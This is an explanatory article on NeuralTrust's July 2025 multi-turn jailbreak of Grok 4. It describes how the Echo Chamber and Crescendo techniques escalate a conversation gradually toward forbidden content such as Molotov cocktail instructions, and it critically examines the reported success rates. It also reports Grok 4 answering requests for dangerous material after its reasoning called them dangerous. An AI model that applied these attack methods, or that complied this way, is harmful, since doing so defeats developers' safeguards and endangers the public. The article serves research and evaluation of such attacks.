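# NeuralTrust's jailbreak of Grok 4, July 2025

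## What did NeuralTrust report, and how did xAI and others respond?

On 11 July 2025 NeuralTrust, a small security company in Barcelona, announced that its researchers had jailbroken Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI had released two days earlier. The researchers got Grok 4 to write instructions for making a Molotov cocktail (a crude petrol bomb) by combining two known techniques, Echo Chamber and Crescendo, which both spread a request over several messages. The model's safeguards had stopped them when they approached the subject too directly.

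A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of writing, including material on poisons and explosives, so the model can usually produce more than its developer wants it to. Developers therefore train it further to refuse certain requests. Many also run filters, which are separate programs or models that check messages or replies and can block them. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan describe the aim of a jailbreak as closing the gap between what a model can do and what it is "willing to do".

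The simplest jailbreaks fit into one message. A multi-turn attack spreads the jailbreak over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply, so that no single message states the harmful aim. It relies on the model using the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, as context for its next reply. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers first described in April 2024, moves from harmless questions to a harmful request in small steps. Echo Chamber, NeuralTrust's own technique, gets the model to build on suggestive material in its earlier replies.

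SecurityWeek reported in *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* that NeuralTrust was founded in 2024 and protects clients' language models from abuse. In its entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research grants, the company lists a gateway that blocks attacks as they happen and a tool for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. It claims there that rival products examine messages in isolation while its own examines the whole conversation. A successful multi-turn attack on a famous model is therefore good advertising for NeuralTrust, which is a reason to want the details of the finding, though not to think it false.

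Ahmad Alobaid, a researcher at NeuralTrust, told SecurityWeek that he had "stumbled" on Echo Chamber while running tests for other purposes. NeuralTrust published the technique on 23 June 2025. *Echo Chamber* (Alobaid, 2025) reported results on five models from OpenAI and Google, but none on Grok, and said that an attacker could combine the technique with others. Three days later, NeuralTrust (2025) called the discovery a wake-up call for the industry in a company statement and said that its gateway and red-teaming tool already covered the attack.

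xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), called it "the most intelligent model in the world" and said it was available to paying subscribers and, through an API, to outside developers. Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) that Musk presented the model in a livestream late that Wednesday night, and that xAI was in an accelerating race with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The launch made Grok 4 a highly visible target for a firm with a new attack to show.

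### The test on Grok 4

NeuralTrust's blog index from that summer lists an 11 July post by Alobaid titled "Grok-4 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Crescendo". The company has since rewritten the post. The current version, Pignati's *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (2025), keeps the July date but has a different author and is marked as updated in October 2026. The press reports of July 2025, several of which quote Alobaid's original wording, are therefore the better guide to what NeuralTrust originally announced.

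The researchers tried to get Grok 4 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, a goal they took from the Crescendo paper. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, they began with Echo Chamber alone, but their opening messages were so direct that Grok 4's safeguards caught them. When they tried again with milder wording, the model's replies drifted towards the goal but stopped short of it. Alobaid wrote in a post quoted by SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* that Echo Chamber "wasn't sufficient on its own". The researchers then switched to Crescendo and got the instructions after two more turns.

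They then tried the combination on other illegal goals from the same paper. The attack obtained the forbidden content in 67% of attempts for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for making methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. In one case Grok 4 produced the harmful content in a single turn, before the researchers had used Crescendo. TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* took this as a sign that Echo Chamber can sometimes succeed alone.

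The attack failed in a third of the attempts at the Molotov cocktail, half of those at methamphetamine and seven in ten of those at the toxin. SecurityWeek quoted NeuralTrust's account of the last stage, at which the model either detects the malicious intent and refuses, or complies. Grok 4 had some working safeguards, since they stopped the direct opening, but they were unreliable against a gradual approach. It is hard to tell how unreliable from the July coverage, because the outlets printed the percentages without the number of attempts.

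Alobaid wrote in his post that attackers can "bypass intent or keyword-based filtering" by working through the conversation as a whole, and he urged developers to test their defences over many turns. He told TechTalks that combining techniques helps attackers because developers have already trained their models to guard against the familiar patterns of each one, and a mixture is less familiar.

### xAI's response

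CSO Online asked xAI for comment and reported in *New Grok-4 AI breached within 48 hours using 'whispered' jailbreaks* that the company "did not immediately respond". No later public comment from xAI on NeuralTrust's finding has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the company examined the attack, disputed it, or made an unannounced change in response.

It is also unclear whether NeuralTrust warned xAI before publishing its blog post on 11 July 2025. Security researchers commonly tell a product's maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the maker has time to fix it, a practice called responsible disclosure. None of the July reports from CSO Online, Infosecurity Magazine, SecurityWeek or TechTalks mentions such a step. Six months later, NeuralTrust's researchers published an academic paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026),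 which included Grok 4 among the models tested. In its ethics statement, they write that they notified the providers of the affected models before "the public release of this work". If so, xAI heard from them before the paper came out, but not necessarily before the blog post. Any warning before the post would have been short, because Grok 4 had been released only two days earlier.

xAI did respond that month to other complaints about Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, an article for Fortune, quoted a company statement about two faults that users had noticed. Asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Asked what it thought about some topic, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and fell into line. xAI wrote that it had "tweaked the prompts" and published the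 details.

xAI also appears to have changed the model's filters. On 10 and 11 July, an anonymous tester gave Grok 4 plain requests for dangerous material, deliberately without a jailbreak, and described the results on the forum LessWrong in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. On 15 July, four days after NeuralTrust's post, the tester added an update noting new keyword filters that blocked certain queries. An update the next day mentioned a brief conversation with a member of xAI's safety staff. The filters may not have been a response to NeuralTrust, since the tester does not connect them with its post and xAI was facing complaints from several sources at once.

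### Two mistakes in the coverage

The trade press began covering the story on Monday 14 July and published more articles over the next two days. The articles mostly agree, but some wrongly described the attack as spanning several conversations. CSO Online wrote that Echo Chamber involves "multiple conversations" which repeat the same idea, and that the model accepts the idea when the attacker opens a new thread and refers back to the earlier chats. SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken*, a short item based on another outlet's report, also said the attackers planted an idea through various conversations.

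NeuralTrust had instead described an attack within a single conversation. In Alobaid's post of 23 June, the suggestive material builds up over the turns of a dialogue. In the company's statement of 26 June, the attacker starts one ordinary-sounding conversation and then asks the model to refer back to what it has already written there. An attack across separate chats would depend on a memory feature that carries material from one chat to the next, so a developer might hope to stop it by switching that feature off. But Echo Chamber needs only the context that any chatbot must keep to hold a conversation.

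The other mistake is to treat the jailbreak as having caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Its entry, *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods*, classes the episode as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that the model's outputs amounted to "realized harm" rather than just a risk. But the people who obtained the instructions were researchers running a test, and the reports of the test don't mention anyone using the instructions or being injured through them. Under the monitor's own distinction between actual and potential harm, the episode should be classed as a potential risk.

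According to the entry's label, an AI system generated the reasoning, and a notice on the page warns readers not to take its contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The explanations attached to individual news articles are also inconsistent. The one for SC Media's article refers to "potential harm" but still puts the event in the incident category. No official body has endorsed that classification, so the entry is not an official finding that Grok 4 hurt someone.

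### The dispute over the missing safety report

While the trade press was covering NeuralTrust's finding, xAI faced heavier criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. Leading developers usually publish this report, also called a system card, with a major model to describe what it can do and how it performed in safety tests. Critics were already watching xAI because an earlier version of Grok had publicly praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks the week before, for which xAI apologised.

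Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that there was no information about any safety tests and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done", as Al-Sibai reported in the Futurism article *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Barak also said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model reputed to be easy to jailbreak, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". His charge was harsher than that of NeuralTrust, which had reported that Grok 4's safeguards stopped its first, direct approach.

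Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called releasing Grok 4 without documentation "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Both men worked for xAI's competitors, and Barak said he had hesitated to post for that reason. Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reporting. Nolan pointed out that xAI had itself promised, along with other developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments.

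Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, answered part of this criticism. He said it was "false" that the company had done no "dangerous capability evals", which test whether a model could give serious help with something like building a weapon. But he published no results, and xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a model card existed or would appear. His denial therefore did not address the main complaint, that nobody outside the company could check. He was also describing a different kind of test from NeuralTrust's. A developer can measure how much a model knows about toxins without finding out whether a user can get around its refusals. Even if Hendrycks was right, his statement does not show whether xAI had tried Crescendo or anything like it on Grok 4 before release.

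Neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai mentions NeuralTrust, and the statements they quote from Barak, Marks and Hendrycks do not refer to its test. Although the criticism and the jailbreak concerned the same model in the same week, the critics' statements do not corroborate the jailbreak, and Hendrycks's denial should not be read as xAI's reply to it. The missing document, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release, and includes a section on the model's potential for abuse.

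## Why can a gradual conversation succeed where a direct request is refused?

Grok 4's safeguards caught NeuralTrust's direct opening, but the model wrote the instructions once the researchers approached the subject gradually. The gradual approach changed the text the model was working from, since a model produces a likely continuation of the whole conversation, not just of the latest message. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, writes this as *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *q*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t*, *H*ₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier messages and replies, and *r*ₜ is the reply of the model *M*. An attacker who cannot get a forbidden reply by rewording *q*ₜ can use earlier messages to change *H*ₜ₋₁.

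Safety training does not prepare models well for gradual conversations. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that developers mostly train models on short examples, in which a single message contains the harmful request. A late message in a long conversation may look nothing like those examples. It can be a bland request for more detail about something the model has already written, with the harmful meaning in earlier turns.

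Salmani and Lewis tested how far safety declines under sustained pressure in three publicly downloadable models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. One copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal while another copy answered, and a separate program labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the goal, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. The program also rated more of the simulated user's messages as harmless as the conversations went on, so harsher requests do not explain the decline. The accumulated conversation is a likelier cause, but the experiment cannot prove it, because a mildly worded message may still pursue the harmful goal, and because repetition, length and earlier concessions all increase together.

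A model's replies can also become unsafe over the course of a conversation without an attacker. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 medical conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. That rate ranged from 24.4% for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third.

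### How Crescendo works

Crescendo exploits this weakness by asking for slightly more in each message while referring to what the model has just written. Russinovich and Salem's *Crescendo* (2025), an article for a general technical audience, compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small favour are more likely to agree to a larger one.

To investigate why gradual requests succeed, Russinovich and colleagues studied Llama 2 70B, a Meta model whose published weights let them see the probability of each possible next word. They chose a trivial goal, a paragraph containing a swear word, and reached it in three requests, each narrower than the last. They measured compliance by the probability that a reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of a refusal.

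The model had a 36.2% chance of complying with the second request when it was sent alone, and a 99.99% chance when the first request and its answer came before it. The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier steps, but only 17.3% of the time without the first. When the researchers reworded the final request to name the swear word instead of referring to the model's own text, compliance fell below 1%, although the request meant the same.

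When the researchers fed the model its previous answer one sentence at a time, compliance rose as the text grew. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. The rise faltered only where the model had remarked that the word was controversial. The result is clear, but it covers one model and one mild task, and the researchers judged compliance by only the first word of the reply.

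*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study by several of Microsoft's researchers. It examines the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the internal patterns behind harmful output. The researchers trained small classifiers to use this activity to tell harmful replies from benign ones. The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time on single-turn exchanges.

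The researchers then applied the classifiers to the final, harmful reply in five successful Crescendo conversations. With the whole conversation in the context, the model's internal activity mostly resembled its activity during benign replies. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request and kept the reply identical, much more of the reply registered as harmful. This suggests that a refusal may never start because at each step the model is in a state that its safety training associates with ordinary help. It would also explain why circuit breakers did little against Crescendo. In earlier tests they had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%, but an automated version of Crescendo still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% on the unprotected model.

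Bullwinkel and colleagues found that gradual attacks depend little on who wrote the earlier text, although researchers often say these attacks exploit a model's tendency to stay consistent with its own words. When they pasted the entire conversation into one user message, readings of the model's internal state were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the last one register as more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others. A model continues from whatever text it has, including its own replies. Spreading the attack over several turns still has a practical advantage, since the model writes the compromising material for the attacker.

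The evidence for this account is limited to five conversations with a small model, and the classifiers may have picked up some difference between short exchanges and long conversations other than harmfulness.

### What the Crescendo paper found

Russinovich and colleagues presented their 2024 paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They first tried Crescendo by hand on seven chat systems and models, with ten tasks each and at most four attempts per task. It succeeded on every task with every system, except that Google's Gemini Ultra did not give instructions for making methamphetamine. In two of the successes, a filter reacted after the model had produced the content.

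They also built a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the attacking messages and judged the results. The tool tried 50 tasks from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, ten times each, with up to ten rounds per attempt. It succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. The average success rate per attempt was lower, at 56.2% for GPT-4 and 82.6% for Gemini Pro, but an attacker who can retry needs only one success. The tool could also withdraw a message that the model had refused and try another, so an attempt could continue after several refusals.

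Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than those of four other jailbreak methods. The paper's summary gives the lead as 29–61%, which is the gap divided by Crescendo's own rate.

Developers have since replaced all the models in these results. Crescendo still works, but less reliably against some newer models. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on 159 harmful tasks in 2026, it succeeded on 78.6% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62.9% with Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 30.8% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2% with GPT-5.

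### How Echo Chamber differs, and why the two combine

Echo Chamber relies more heavily on the model's own replies. The attacker opens with innocuous-looking text that hints at a subject without asking for anything forbidden. The model develops the hint in its reply, and the attacker then refers back to the most useful part and asks the model to expand on it. Each elaboration adds more suggestive material to the context, which makes the next one more likely. The attacker never has to state the harmful idea, because the model has already written it.

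Echo Chamber can stall for the same reason, since an attacker who only asks for more of what is already there may go round in circles or drift away from the goal. Alobaid and colleagues write that Crescendo can often complete the attack when this happens, because its questions are chosen to move towards the goal. Echo Chamber can in turn replace much of Crescendo's build-up by filling the context with related material beforehand. This fits what happened with Grok 4, where Crescendo finished what Echo Chamber had begun. How much the combination helps in general is unknown, because Alobaid and colleagues treat it as outside the scope of their paper and give no success rates for it.

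### Two sets of results for Echo Chamber

In June 2025 Alobaid reported NeuralTrust's first success rates for Echo Chamber. They were above 90% in four of eight categories of forbidden content (sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography), about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. Most successes took one to three turns. The categories came from the Crescendo paper, which lists Molotov cocktails, methamphetamine and toxins under illegal activities. The goals that NeuralTrust later set for Grok 4 were therefore in one of the two categories where Echo Chamber had the lowest success rates.

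The description of the test is inconsistent. Eight categories, two versions of the attack and ten attempts with each version make 160 attempts per model, but Alobaid gives the total as 200. He writes in one place that he tested two models but names five in another, and he gives no separate results for any of them. SecurityWeek reported the figures as 200 attempts on each of the five.

The academic paper that Alobaid and colleagues published in January 2026 is more careful, and its figures are much lower. They ran automated versions of Echo Chamber, Crescendo and DAN on seven OpenAI and Google models, using 12 AdvBench tasks. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is an older single-message jailbreak that circulated among ordinary users. Overall, Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, Crescendo in 28.6% and DAN in 9.5%. The paper gives percentages for each model but no counts, so the table adds the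 counts that fit them, assuming one run per task.

| Model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7% (8 of 11) | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 25.0% (3 of 12) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.3% (7 of 12) | 50.0% (6 of 12) | 25.0% (3 of 12) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.5% (6 of 11) | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 0% (0 of 12) |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% (6 of 12) | 16.7% (2 of 12) | 0% (0 of 12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% (5 of 11) | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 16.7% (2 of 12) |
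| GPT-5 mini | 18.2% (2 of 11) | 16.7% (2 of 12) | 0% (0 of 12) |
| GPT-5 nano | 16.7% (2 of 12) | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 0% (0 of 12) |
| All seven | 45.0% (36 of 80) | 28.6% (24 of 84) | 9.5% (8 of 84) |

Testing seven models on 12 tasks should give 84 runs. Crescendo has all 84, but Echo Chamber has 80, with one missing for each of four models. The paper does not explain why. Even if all four missing runs had failed, Echo Chamber's success rate would be 42.9%, still well above Crescendo's.

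Echo Chamber did better on violence, hacking and misinformation, but Crescendo did better on fraud, with a success rate of 66.7% against 50.0%. None of the three attacks got any model to write the computer virus that one task called for. On the two GPT-5 models, the newest in the test, Echo Chamber succeeded in 4 of 23 runs and Crescendo in 5 of 24, so Echo Chamber's overall lead comes entirely from the older models. With so few runs per model, one success changes a model's success rate by eight or nine percentage points. The comparison did not include Grok 4, which appears only in a small test that the researchers carried out by hand.

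The June and January tests used different tasks and had only one model in common, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the gap between their results does not mean that Echo Chamber became half as effective in six months.

The ranking of the attacks also depends on how researchers judge success. In the January test, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the attacking messages and judged the replies. A second judging step and a manual review of the most successful cases reduced the risk of error. Zhang and colleagues, who did not test Echo Chamber, found that changing how success is judged can reverse a ranking. When they required three different automated judges to agree, Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74.2% of tasks to 64.8%, while a rival attack's rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Allowing the attacker fewer tries also sharply reduced the success of some methods but barely affected Crescendo.

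### The GPT-5 jailbreak

A month after jailbreaking Grok 4, NeuralTrust jailbroke the chat version of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and NeuralTrust published Jordà's *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (2025) the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* noted that storytelling replaced Crescendo, which had been used in the Grok 4 attack. Once the model has begun a story, a request for more detail looks like a request to continue the plot, and the model tends to keep to what the story has already established. The United Nations University article *AI Social Engineering* mentions that another team, SPLX, had also reported jailbreaks of GPT-5 by then.

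Jordà tried a single goal, the Molotov cocktail again, and recorded one success without giving the number of attempts. This shows that the attack could work on GPT-5, but not how often. The automated test of January 2026 gives success rates for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, but these are smaller models and the attack did not include the storytelling.

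## How much do the reported success rates prove?

NeuralTrust needed only one success to show that Grok 4 could be jailbroken, and it had several. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red teaming often serves as this kind of "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common they are. Reporting success rates of 67%, 50% and 30% is a stronger claim, and to judge it a reader would need to know how many attempts the rates were based on and how often Grok 4 would have given the same content without the attack.

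### How many attempts?

Neither the July press reports nor NeuralTrust's current page gives the number of attempts. Assuming that NeuralTrust rounded the percentages to whole numbers, the smallest tests that could produce them are two successes in three attempts for 67%, one in two for 50%, and three in ten for 30%. If the researchers tried every goal equally often, they must have made at least 30 attempts at each, the smallest number that gives all three percentages. That would mean at least 90 conversations in the two days after the release. More probably, the number of attempts differed from goal to goal and was small for some.

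A confidence interval shows how much a small number of attempts matters. It gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, warns that the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, fails on small samples. If every attempt succeeds, for instance, the interval shrinks to nothing and wrongly suggests certainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of yes-or-no results. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, its limits are

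(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies this formula to the smallest possible tests and to 30 attempts per goal. The counts are hypothetical.

| Goal | Reported rate | Smallest possible test | 95% interval | With 30 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail | 67% | 2 of 3 | 21–94% | 20 of 30 | 49–81% |
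| Methamphetamine | 50% | 1 of 2 | 9–91% | 15 of 30 | 33–67% |
| Toxin | 30% | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 9 of 30 | 17–48% |

With only three attempts at the Molotov cocktail, the true success rate could be anywhere from one in five to more than nine in ten. The smallest tests would also be too small to show that the toxin was harder to obtain than the Molotov cocktail, though 30 attempts at each would make that difference fairly clear.

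The real uncertainty is greater than the intervals indicate. The formula is valid only if every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt influences another, but NeuralTrust's researchers softened their wording after Grok 4 caught their first opening. It is unclear from the reports whether the researchers counted that opening as a failure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they also chose the goals by hand, so the rates do not show how Grok 4 would have handled other forbidden subjects.

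The "48 hours" in the headlines is the time between Grok 4's launch and NeuralTrust's announcement, so it doesn't measure how hard the attack was. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the time spent attacking instead. One model took about ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The speaker calls this metric rough, but it would have been informative for Grok 4.

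### Was the combination better than its parts?

TechTalks wrote that the combined attack was "more effective than using either method in isolation". To show this, NeuralTrust would have needed to test Echo Chamber alone, Crescendo alone and the two together on the same goals, with the same number of attempts for each. The July reports describe one conversation in which Echo Chamber stalled and Crescendo then succeeded, and another in which Echo Chamber was enough. They mention no test of Crescendo alone, which might have worked as well on Grok 4 as the combination. Its inventors had succeeded with it on nearly every task they tried by hand in 2024.

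NeuralTrust also didn't report a success rate for plain, direct requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare jailbreak testing to a medical trial, in which researchers judge a new treatment against the standard one. In this comparison, direct requests are the standard treatment.

### The rewritten account

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, says that reports of multi-turn tests should include, among other things, the maximum number of turns, whether the testers reset the conversation between trials, and whether a single harmful reply counts as success. Pignati gives some of these details in the current version of NeuralTrust's post. According to Pignati, the researchers worked by hand between 9 and 11 July through the live API, without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or operator places before a conversation). They reset the session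 between tests and required step-by-step output that matched the goal.

All this is plausible, but it comes from a version last updated 15 months after the test, and one of its claims conflicts with the original. Pignati writes that Crescendo succeeded within two turns "in every case" where Echo Chamber had established a foothold. According to the original post, as quoted by SecurityWeek, the final push "typically succeeds within two iterations", but the model sometimes detected the malicious intent and refused. The two accounts agree only if a refusal at that stage is taken to mean there was no foothold, which would make Pignati's claim true by definition.

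Other figures on the page are also unreliable. Pignati says that 73% of companies or systems have an exploitable weakness, but he attributes the figure to NeuralTrust's own data in one place and to a survey by the research firm Gartner in another. He also compares Grok 4's 30–67% with a 10% success rate for a "hardened" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, without explaining who measured the 10% or how. If "hardened" means protected by a strong system prompt, the comparison is unfair, because by his own account Grok 4 had none.

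### A second test by hand

NeuralTrust's academic paper on Echo Chamber contains a separate test that does include Grok 4. Alobaid and colleagues applied Echo Chamber by hand to five chat systems and models, with three tasks: a racist manifesto, an article calling all vaccines unsafe, and a recipe for a Molotov cocktail. The attack succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Grok 4 produced all three texts, and the only failure was GPT-4.1's refusal to give the Molotov recipe.

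In July, by contrast, Echo Chamber alone had stalled on the same Molotov cocktail task. The rules of the later test may explain the difference. The researchers allowed themselves up to four attempts per task, and in most attempts they edited any message the model refused and sent it again. Where the chat service did not allow editing, they started again. A single "attempt" could include several tries at the same step, and a tick in the results means only that at least one of the attempts worked. The researchers may also have improved their wording since July, or xAI may have changed the model.

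The two accounts are therefore compatible. Echo Chamber could sometimes jailbreak Grok 4 without Crescendo, which weakens the case that the combination was necessary. It is unknown how often this worked, because the paper's table records whether each task succeeded but not how many attempts it took.

### Could repeated tries explain the success?

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An attacker can exploit this just by trying repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With a 30% chance per try, at least one of four tries succeeds 76% of the time. An attack that weak, with four tries per task, would succeed on all three tasks of NeuralTrust's second manual test 44% of the time.

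According to Alobaid and colleagues, Yang and colleagues argue that the success of some multi-turn attacks may simply reflect this kind of resampling. Every turn is another chance for the attack to succeed, and TechTalks describes rewording and retrying after a refusal as part of Crescendo itself.

In experiments on older, smaller models, repeating a harmful request was sometimes enough to get a harmful reply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. None succeeded when they took one reply per request. When they took 100 replies per request at a common default level of randomness, an automated judge scored at least one reply as a success for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at 42%. A cruder check, which counted any reply without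 a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, partly because it accepted incoherent text.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled up to 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests, also from Llama 2 7B, with the randomness set very high. They succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by other researchers, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different judges. Many of the requests were also not very harmful, and the model answered 31% of them the first time it was asked.

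The number of tries can decide which attack looks better. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that uses a second model to refine its messages with one that resends randomly altered versions of the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refined attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests and the simple one on 43.5% when each could query the model five times. With 100 queries, the simple attack succeeded on 96.0% and the refined one on 91.5%.

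But repetition doesn't fully explain the success of multi-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, allowed one attempt per conversation and still found that they succeeded more often than single messages with the same harmful aims. In the Microsoft experiment with a swear word, the earlier exchange made the model far more likely to comply with the same request, without any retries.

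The formula is also only a rough guide to what a human attacker can do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may not describe attacks that adapt, or requests that differ in difficulty. Resending a wording that the model always refuses won't help, but a person who learns from each refusal may do better than independent tries would.

Separating the effect of the conversation on Grok 4 from the effect of persistence would require sending the plain request as many times as the attack queried the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this baseline. Alobaid and colleagues checked that the models in their automated experiment refused direct requests, but Grok 4 was not one of those models. A single refusal is also weak evidence, as the results for Llama 2 show.

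### Did Grok 4 need a sophisticated attack?

Other tests from the same week suggest that much simpler methods worked. The anonymous tester on LessWrong obtained material on chemical weapons, drug synthesis and extremist propaganda with plain requests, adding at most a weak excuse such as an educational purpose. Summaries of the model's reasoning often described a request as dangerous or illegal before the model answered it anyway. The tester published examples but no count of refusals, so the post shows that direct requests could work but not how reliably.

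On 14 July the security company SplxAI published a larger test, *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025). The company ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that its own software had strengthened. It gave scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 |
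| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 |
| Grok 4, strengthened | 93.60 | 100.00 |

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 followed hostile instructions in over 99% of SplxAI's prompt injection attempts, which try to make a model abandon its assigned task. A well-known jailbreak that had been public for more than a year worked on the third test run. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* concluded that businesses need to provide their own security.

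SplxAI does not explain how it calculated the scores, and it tested the system prompts only for a finance chatbot. It also published no scores for GPT-4o with a system prompt, so its results do not show which model was safer in a typical product. Microsoft, which sells Grok 4 to its cloud customers and so has little reason to disparage it, gives some support to the view that Grok 4 is less safe than other models. It writes in its catalogue that its own evaluations found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offers in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, but it gives no figures.

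If Grok 4 was so compliant, it is odd that NeuralTrust met refusals at all, yet between a third and seven tenths of its attempts failed. This is odder still if Pignati is right that the researchers used no system prompt, because SplxAI found almost no resistance when it tested the model that way.

The firms may have been measuring different things. SplxAI's scenarios included leaks of restricted data and other failures, while NeuralTrust, according to Pignati, counted only step-by-step instructions as successes. The version of the model may also matter. The LessWrong tester seems to have used the consumer service, which has its own system prompt, and xAI later reported that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers.

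The wording of the requests is another possible explanation. Under xAI's published policy, Grok 4 should refuse requests that show a clear intent to do harm. If the July model already followed this rule, it might have refused an opening that revealed a harmful purpose but answered a neutral technical question about something far more dangerous. Later evidence fits this explanation. xAI's model card of August 2025 said that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, even with a jailbreak. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that the model complied with a plain request about a nerve agent the following week, though it later began to refuse some such requests. The post suggests that xAI's test may have relied on queries that openly stated a wish to do harm.

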